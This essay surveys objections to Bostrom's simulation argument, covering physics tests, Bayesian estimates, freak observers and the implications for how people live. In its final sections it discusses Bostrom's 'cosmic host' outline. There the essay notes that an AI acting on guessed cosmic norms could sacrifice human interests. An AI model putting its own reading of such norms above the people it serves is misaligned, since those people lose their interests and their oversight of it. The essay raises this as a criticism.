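The 2003 paper's third alternative is that almost all people with experiences like ours are simulated. You could be in a simulation even if that were false. Birch suggests that the true laws of physics might be so much stricter than the ones we observe that simulating you takes a computer the size of a galaxy. There might then be very few simulated people. In the FAQ, Bostrom obscures this difference by wording the third alternative as "we are almost certainly living in a computer simulation", which is a claim about us rather than about the proportion of people who are simulated.

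Birch concludes that Bostrom can defend only a list of four alternatives, the original three plus "I am simulated", and that this longer list does not constrain your credence. The second conclusion goes too far. Suppose you give the first two alternatives a combined credence of 0.7. The other 0.3 covers the possibilities that you are simulated or that almost everyone is. But if almost everyone is simulated, then by the indifference principle you should be nearly certain that you are too. So nearly all of the 0.3 has to go to your being simulated, which is the result Bostrom wanted.

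Birch can still ask whether the principle applies to someone with our evidence. Having accurate evidence about computing suggests that you are outside a simulation if simulators usually give their subjects false physics, but not if they usually copy the real physics. Birch sees no reason to expect simulators to be honest about physics. There is some reason, because an ancestor-simulation imitates its makers' own past, though Bostrom's definition also allows variations on that past.

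Birch argues that simulators could fake the appearance of a powerful computer for a single observer far more easily than they could simulate one. This is his reply to the suggestion that we need not assume the simulators are honest, because a real computer must be at least as powerful as any computer it simulates. Bostrom can hardly object, since he argues that simulators need to compute only appearances. We cannot find out how often simulators deceive, so this dispute depends on guesses about why anyone would run a simulation.

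### Would civilisations abstain?

The philosopher Preston Greene argued in 2020 that running ancestor-simulations is dangerous for any civilisation that might itself be simulated. If simulated people run simulations, and the people in those run more, the computers in the unsimulated world must do all the computing. Their owners might shut the simulation down.

Harris, in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*, uses Greene's warning to argue for the second alternative. No civilisation can be sure that it is unsimulated. Even if its own simulations need little computing power, the people in them will probably want to run simulations too, adding layers until the computers at the bottom run out of capacity. The simulators at some level might also intervene earlier to protect themselves. Better technology doesn't remove the danger, because no finite computer can support endless layers. Harris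 therefore expects civilisations to avoid running simulations out of self-preservation. He anticipates the objection that humans have been reckless about climate change and nuclear weapons. In those cases, he argues, each country can gain by carrying on while others hold back, whereas a civilisation that runs simulations endangers itself and so has a reason to stop whatever others do.

Bostrom replies that the abstention would have to be almost universal. If half of all civilisations reach the posthuman stage, and only one in 10,000 of those runs ancestor-simulations but runs a million of them, his formula still gives 50 simulated people for every unsimulated one. Individuals within an abstaining civilisation could also run simulations. Harris could answer that a civilisation afraid of being switched off would police its members closely, and fear would probably be a stronger motive for this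 than moral disapproval.

But the deterrent weakens as more civilisations heed it. If almost nobody runs simulations, almost nobody lives in one, and a civilisation that works this out has little to fear from running some. Once it decides to run them, though, it has reason to think that others in its position did the same, and the danger returns. Harris reports that Greene found the decision unstable for this kind of reason. It is hard to see how such an unstable motive could hold back all but a minute fraction of civilisations, so Bostrom's position is stronger here.

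Bostrom also thinks simulators could limit the computing power they need without a catastrophe. They could stop a simulated civilisation from using too much of it, or end the civilisation without ending the individuals in it. Most civilisations would then be simulated ones that never run simulations of their own.

The only posthuman civilisation we are likely to observe is our own, if we become one, and even that might not settle whether we live in a simulation. Bostrom believes that running ancestor-simulations ourselves would show that we are simulated, but Harris doubts this. Running them would count against our living in a simulation that forbids further simulations, but not against our living in one that allows them.

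### Tests and limits from physics

Silas Beane and two fellow physicists proposed an experimental test. When physicists simulate the forces inside atomic nuclei, they usually represent space as a grid of points. If our simulators did the same, physics would work slightly differently along the grid than diagonally across it. The most energetic cosmic rays have the shortest wavelengths and would be affected most, so they might arrive more often from some directions than others. Bostrom objects that physicists already use improved methods that remove this effect, as Beane and his colleagues acknowledge, and that a uniform grid across the observable universe would waste a colossal amount of computing power. Finding the pattern would be remarkable, though space might have such a structure naturally. Its absence would rule out only crude simulations.

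Another result, from 2017, was that a standard method on classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems. Some media reported this as proof that we are not simulated. Bostrom answers that the simulators could use quantum computers, or fake the readings on our instruments without simulating the physics.

In 2025 the astrophysicist Franco Vazza calculated how much energy a simulation would need. He considered the whole visible universe, the Earth alone, and the Earth at a lower resolution that would still fit observations of high-energy neutrinos. In every case he found the requirements either physically impossible or astronomically large for simulators who live under our laws of physics. Bostrom dismisses the calculation because it assumes a fully comprehensive simulation. This is a little unfair, since two of Vazza's cases leave out most of the universe. But Bostrom's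 main point still holds, because Vazza calculates the energy needed to simulate a planet as a physical object, whereas Bostrom's argument requires simulating only the appearances. To refute him, a physicist would have to show that even the minimum computing needed to keep everyone on Earth fooled is too much.

Bostrom adds that the simulators' universe might have different physics and far more powerful computers. That would defend the simulation hypothesis against Vazza's objection, but not the simulation argument, whose estimates of computing power are based on the physics we know.

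Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, make the boldest claim, that our universe is "definitely not a simulation". They start from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem. Any consistent formal system that can express basic arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer could list, has true statements that it cannot prove. They apply this to a future theory of quantum gravity, and suggest that the unprovable truths would include physical facts, such as the exact microscopic states of particular black holes. To account for these facts, they add a "non-algorithmic" layer to the theory and hold that this layer exists in nature. A simulation runs on algorithms, so they conclude that it could not include such a layer.

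This does not follow from Gödel's theorem, which limits what one can prove about a system, not whether a computer can run it. The Game of Life, in which simple rules switch the squares of a grid on and off, runs on any laptop, yet no algorithm can answer every question about how its patterns will develop. Faizal and colleagues cite many undecidable problems in physics, such as whether a quantum material has an energy gap. But these are questions about whole classes of idealised systems, and a simulator does not need a general answer to compute what happens next in one system. To make their case, they would have to identify a physical process whose outcomes no computer could generate. They also draw support from J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no computer can, but that argument is heavily disputed.

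Bostrom does not discuss their paper in the FAQ, but one can infer a reply from his comments on Vazza. Even if the deepest level of physics is uncomputable, simulators would only have to supply the measurements people actually make, each of which is a finite record.

The simulation hypothesis is still testable in principle. Bostrom notes that the simulators could open a window in front of you with a message that you live in a simulation. He also points to indirect evidence. If we found a danger that destroys practically every advanced civilisation, the first alternative would become more likely and the third less so. If we approached technological maturity with no such danger in sight, the reverse would be true.

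Greene warns against experiments to test whether we are simulated, as well as against running simulations. People who discovered that they were simulated would behave differently from unsimulated people, which could ruin a simulation meant for studying history and give its makers a reason to end it. Bostrom agrees that we should probably not run a decisive test if one existed, but he doubts that anyone could design one, because the simulators could fake the result. He considers philosophical arguments safe, since unsimulated civilisations would come up with the same ones.

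### Even odds and freak observers

The astronomer David Kipping (2020), in *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, treats the first two alternatives as a single hypothesis, that nobody creates simulated worlds with conscious inhabitants. He gives this hypothesis a prior probability of one half, and gives the other half to the hypothesis that somebody does create them. If nobody does, you are certainly unsimulated. If somebody does, there is one real world and some number N of simulated ones, so your chance of being in the real one is 1/(N + 1). Averaging over the two hypotheses gives:

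P(unsimulated) = 1/2 + 1/(2(N + 1))

With nine simulated worlds, the probability that you are unsimulated is 55 percent. With a million, it is barely above 50 percent, but however many there are, you remain slightly more likely to be unsimulated than simulated. The fact that humanity has not yet created any such worlds hardly changes the result. If we ever created them, the first hypothesis would be false, and the probability that we are unsimulated would drop to nearly zero.

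The 50 percent limit comes entirely from the even prior. If you gave each of Bostrom's three alternatives a prior of one third, the same method would put your chance of being simulated just below a third. Kipping remarks that even odds may be too generous to the simulation side, because it is the more complex hypothesis. His calculation is a good answer to Elon Musk's "one in billions", since Musk assumes that the simulations exist. Bostrom doesn't, and has little reason to disagree with Kipping about anything except the prior. Evidence on whether programs can be conscious, or on how often civilisations survive, would do more to settle the probability than further work on the formula.

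The philosopher Lyle Crawford objects to the counting itself. According to some cosmological theories, long after the stars have died, random fluctuations of matter will very rarely produce a conscious brain, complete with false memories. Given endless time, these "freak observers", or Boltzmann brains, would outnumber ordinary and simulated people combined. By Bostrom's kind of reasoning, you should then conclude that you are probably one of them. Crawford infers that something must be wrong with the reasoning. Bostrom prefers to blame the cosmological theories, and says that most cosmologists now treat the problem as a reason to reject them. Thomas, in *Simulation expectation*, excludes freak observers from his count and leaves Crawford's question open. Cosmologists might answer it by showing that the universe will not last long enough for freak observers to become the majority.

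Bostrom needs to explain why we may not reject any theory on which most people are simulated, as we reject theories on which most observers are freak observers. The best explanation is that a freak observer's beliefs about cosmology are as random as its memories, so a theory that implies you are probably a freak observer destroys your evidence for that theory. Simulated people are in the same position only if their simulators mislead them about physics, as Birch fears. If ancestor-simulations mostly reproduce the real laws, then simulated people have good evidence that such simulations are possible, and Crawford's comparison fails.

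## What the argument implies for superintelligence and the far future

If you accept the simulation argument, you cannot expect our descendants to run many ancestor-simulations and also be confident that you are not in one. If either of the first two alternatives is true, our descendants will almost certainly not run them, unless our civilisation is a rare exception. So if they do run them, the third alternative is almost certainly true, and you are probably simulated yourself. Someone who sees a 30 percent chance that our descendants will run huge numbers of ancestor-simulations should therefore put the chance of being simulated at about 30 percent or more.

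In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) argues that the many people who are sure they are not simulated have to accept at least one of the first two alternatives. He calls this conclusion pessimistic because it counts against a popular hopeful forecast, in which the posthuman world is full of free and wealthy individuals who still have human-like motives. Some of those individuals would surely want to simulate the past. The pessimism depends on one's values, though, since a world that had lost interest in ancestor-simulations, or effectively banned them, might still be very good.

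### How progress shifts the alternatives

Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly one of the three alternatives is true and that you give each a credence of one third. Now suppose humanity comes close to technological maturity without meeting any serious danger, which you judge four times as probable if the first alternative is false as if it is true. The three alternatives now have weights of 1, 4 and 4, so your credence in the first falls to 1/9 and your credence in each of the others rises to 4/9. Your credence that you are simulated has therefore risen from 33 percent to about 44 percent, although you observed nothing about simulations.

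This calculation assumes that simulated civilisations develop as far as unsimulated ones. Bostrom suggests in the 2003 paper that they may not, because simulating even one posthuman civilisation might take too much computing power. By his figures, a single planet-sized computer inside the simulation would perform far more computation in a second than all human thought so far has required. Simulators might therefore end a simulation when its inhabitants are about to become posthuman.

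If simulators usually stop simulations early, a safe approach to maturity could be as surprising under the third alternative as under the first. The weights would then be 1, 4 and 1, which gives credences of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and smooth progress would be evidence *against* the simulation hypothesis. Bostrom says we may hope for the third alternative, since it makes the first less likely, but that the second is our best hope if simulators tend to stop early.

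Progress in AI is ambiguous evidence about the first alternative, extinction before technological maturity. Superintelligence would bring maturity much closer, but Bostrom also lists a badly programmed superintelligence among the ways humanity could die out. Building more capable machines therefore does little to discredit this alternative until we have survived them.

### Extinction and shutdown

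The first alternative amounts to a forecast of doom. In the 2003 paper, Bostrom writes this as

Cr(DOOM | f_P ≈ 0) ≈ 1

where Cr is your credence and DOOM is the hypothesis that humankind will go extinct before reaching a posthuman stage. Evidence about our own case could override the general record of civilisations. If we saw a giant meteor approaching, for instance, we would have reason to think ourselves unusually unlucky.

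The formula is slightly too strong, because civilisation might collapse permanently without everyone dying. The broader idea of an existential risk fits better because it covers such a collapse as well as extinction. Bostrom defines it as a risk that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

Even if humanity dies out, the first alternative could be false, because it concerns all civilisations at our level. Turchin, Batin and colleagues (2019), in *Simulation Typology and Termination Risks*, point out that an alien civilisation could simulate us even if we never simulate anyone, perhaps to estimate how common other civilisations are. They accept that our extinction, if inevitable, would suggest that other civilisations are fragile too.

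People in a simulation also face the risk that somebody switches it off. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom puts this third on his list of possible causes of sudden extinction, which he ranks roughly by probability. He places it below nuclear war and the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, and above badly programmed superintelligence, an engineered virus and an asteroid impact. He offers the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. He also says it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave shutdown off the list until someone refutes the simulation argument.

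That justifies including shutdown, but not placing it so high. The risk depends on how likely we are to be simulated and how likely our simulators are to shut us down, and the simulation argument gives no information about the second probability. If you think there is a 20 percent chance that we are simulated, and simulators shut down 1 percent of such worlds per century, the risk is 0.2 percent per century. If you think simulators nearly always shut down such worlds within a century, the risk is almost 20 percent.

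Turchin and colleagues try to narrow this range by asking which kinds of simulation would be most common. They expect simulations that need few resources to dominate, such as those centred on one person or on the origin of the first human-level AI. Most of these would end once they had modelled the arrival of superintelligence or a global catastrophe. The researchers conclude that the likeliest kinds, except simulations meant to resurrect the dead, will end within a few hundred years at most.

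But there can be many simulations without many people in them. Bostrom calculates that single-person simulations would have to outnumber ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them. If simulating brains takes up most of the computing, simulating 100 billion people one at a time would take about as much computing as simulating them together. The estimate of a few hundred years therefore depends heavily on guesses about what simulators want.

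### Should the possibility change how people live?

In *How To Live In A Simulation*, Hanson thinks the possibility that you live in a simulation should change how you act, at least a little, because your decisions should reflect all the worlds you might be in, weighted by their probability. If every simulation reproduced the whole of human history, almost nothing would change. But he expects many to be partial and short, and perhaps the vast majority to exist for entertainment.

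Hanson imagines a simulation of a party at the turn of the millennium, run for one night so that a visitor from the future can attend. A simulated guest who knew this would have no reason to save for retirement or to help the poor in Ethiopia, because the simulation includes neither. The guest would have good reason to keep the visitor amused and to discourage anyone from leaving. None of us knows anything so specific, but Hanson thinks the possibilities generally suggest that, all else being equal, you should live more for today, care less about distant people who may be only background, be entertaining, and keep famous people interested in you.

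Some of Hanson's other advice conflicts with this. He says you should want your world to look likely to become rich, because the simulators' own world presumably did become rich, and a world of people who live for today doesn't look likely to. He also says that if simulators reward good behaviour, you should live in a way they would find praiseworthy, which probably rules out caring less about others. In the FAQ, Bostrom grants that Hanson's points may be sound as far as they go, but finds them weak and partly outweighed by other considerations.

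The 2003 paper argues that if no civilisation can be sure that it is unsimulated, then even the unsimulated one has a reason to behave well in case somebody is judging it. Bostrom speculates that this could produce a universal ethical imperative, with each civilisation's reason for behaving morally adding to everyone else's. This works only if people expect simulators to reward something like ordinary morality, and the simulators Hanson describes might prefer an entertaining fight.

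Jenkins (2006), in *Historical Simulations*, goes further than Hanson and concludes that planning beyond 2050 is futile. He thinks it highly probable that we live in a historical simulation, and that its makers will end it when the technology to create such simulations becomes widely available, because they will want to avoid simulations within simulations. He estimates that this will happen in 2050.

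Even if he is right about the probabilities, "futile" is too strong. Someone who is 90 percent sure that the world will end in 2050 should still give what happens afterwards a tenth of its usual weight. That might justify saving less for old age, but it is a poor reason to ignore a threat to all future generations, because a tenth of so large a stake is still enormous.

*How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism* draws a milder conclusion, that we should be modest about claims that influencing the far future is vastly better than helping people and animals sooner. Simply discounting the far future for the chance of shutdown adds little support, for the reason just given. The case is stronger if many short simulations contain people who reason as you do, because when you decide to help those around you, they probably do the same. Each of those decisions does some good, while work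 on the far future does good only in the worlds that last.

Bostrom advises people to live much as they would anyway. In the 2003 paper, he argues that we know so little about why posthumans would create a world like ours that ordinary empirical study is our best guide to how they have set it up. If we see that saving for retirement usually works, for example, we should go on saving. In the FAQ, he makes one significant exception. He thinks it plausible that simulations matter to the development of superintelligence, because they may affect what a superintelligence chooses to do and how we should create one.

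### What a superintelligence might owe to others

According to Habdank's *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), Bostrom suggests in *Superintelligence* (2014) that an AI with modest goals might behave in ways it expects simulators to reward if it thinks it might well be simulated. Habdank proposes "Simulation Theology", a constructed worldview in which the world exists for humanity's sake, and wants researchers to test whether an AI that held it would protect people more reliably.

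In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom considers what we should want a superintelligence to be like if beings far more powerful than us already exist. The paper is a bullet-point outline labelled version 0.5. He seems not to have released a later version, and his 2025 FAQ still cites the 2024 manuscript.

He defines a cosmic host as an entity, or set of entities, whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale of existence. He thinks one probably exists, because there are several independent ways this could be true. If the simulation hypothesis is true, there is at least one simulator. An infinite universe would contain infinitely many advanced civilisations, as would the multiverse that some physical theories imply. A god would also count, as would a superintelligence that we built ourselves.

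The members of a host might share norms. Advanced societies could converge on similar values, or members with different values could coordinate, either by dealing directly or by predicting one another's choices. Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons for us to respect such norms. The prudential reason is that the host may treat us according to our behavior. A simulator could do this at any time, and other members might do it if we ever met them.

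His moral reasons are more varied. Cosmic norms might be part of what morality consists of. Even if they aren't, we may owe others some deference. For example, if everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, you may have a moral reason to leave it open, even if you are strong enough to insist on closing it. And if there are objective moral truths, beings who surpass us in nearly every other kind of knowledge probably know them better than we do.

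Bostrom concludes from this that we should try to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen". He compares this to parents raising children to respect their community's norms. Such an AI would cooperate with the host and contribute to the common good. It could probably use some resources for its own purposes, but it would not get to decide how much its own wishes count. For instance, if it thought "one civilisation one vote" was the fairest rule but the established order gave older civilisations more votes, it should not insist on its own rule no matter what.

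Bostrom also argues that the host may want us to build superintelligence. Humans are poor at discovering cosmic norms and have little power to act on them. A superintelligence would be better at both. If it were fully aligned with the host, it would shut itself down if it concluded that the host would prefer it not to exist.

For this reason, Bostrom thinks a delay of a few decades probably matters little to the host in itself. It matters more if it raises the chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence. He compares two six-month pauses: a developer with a year's lead voluntarily stops to check its safety measures, or world leaders impose a global moratorium. He considers the moratorium more likely to become permanent, because attitudes may harden and regulators may gain power. The developer's pause is less likely to last because its rivals will eventually catch up.

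Bostrom infers that, other things being equal, the host would disfavour delays that significantly raise the chance of permanent failure. But he admits that timing could also have an important effect on an AI's character, and that he cannot tell in which direction. A hostile superintelligence might be worse for the host than none, so the host could prefer a long moratorium if it made a cooperative superintelligence much more likely.

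### How much of the case depends on simulators

Even if a cosmic host exists, the paper's practical conclusions depend on a chain of assumptions:

- The members of the host reason in a way that lets them predict one another.
- They can coordinate, perhaps across distances that a signal would take millions of years to cross, or between universes that no signal can cross.
- They care about what happens in places they do not control.
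- Their shared preferences give us a reason to act.
- A superintelligence could find out what those preferences are.

If each assumption had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold would be only about one third. The last two seem the least secure. It is prudent to obey a rule that exists only because one party can overpower the others, but there is little moral reason to. Bostrom also says little about what the norms require beyond modesty and cooperation, and an AI that guessed wrongly about them could sacrifice human interests for beings who had never asked for it. He suggests that humanity could hold resources in reserve until it hears from the host or comes closer to matching the host's knowledge. An AI that waited in the same way would be less likely to make this mistake.

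Without the simulation hypothesis, the host would probably still exist, since an infinite universe is enough, but it would no longer include a simulator, the member with the most power over us. A simulator could reward us or end our world, whereas a civilisation too far away for its signals ever to reach us can influence us only if we, or our AI, choose to act on guesses about how it would respond. The prudential case therefore becomes much weaker. The moral case weakens only somewhat, because other civilisations' wishes count even if they can't punish us, but a civilisation that our actions will never affect has less reason to object to them.

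The argument against delaying superintelligence holds up best, because it fits a host that cannot reach us and has to hope that we build superintelligence ourselves. Bostrom notes that a simulator could choose whether and when superintelligence appears in our world, unless something kept it from interfering.

If simulators end most simulations soon after superintelligence arrives, as Turchin and colleagues expect, we may have a reason to delay it, because delay would prolong everyone's life. Bostrom points out that delay might reduce the computing power the simulators need if the simulation is due to end in a fixed year, but would increase it if the simulation is due to run until superintelligence appears. Without knowing the simulators' plans, we cannot tell whether the simulation hypothesis favours speed or caution.

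Bostrom's most recent case for speed, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), sets simulation hypotheses aside and considers only the interests of people who already exist. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. According to the abstract, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy would often be to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Bostrom says he would not argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance, but thinks it may form part of a more plausible view.
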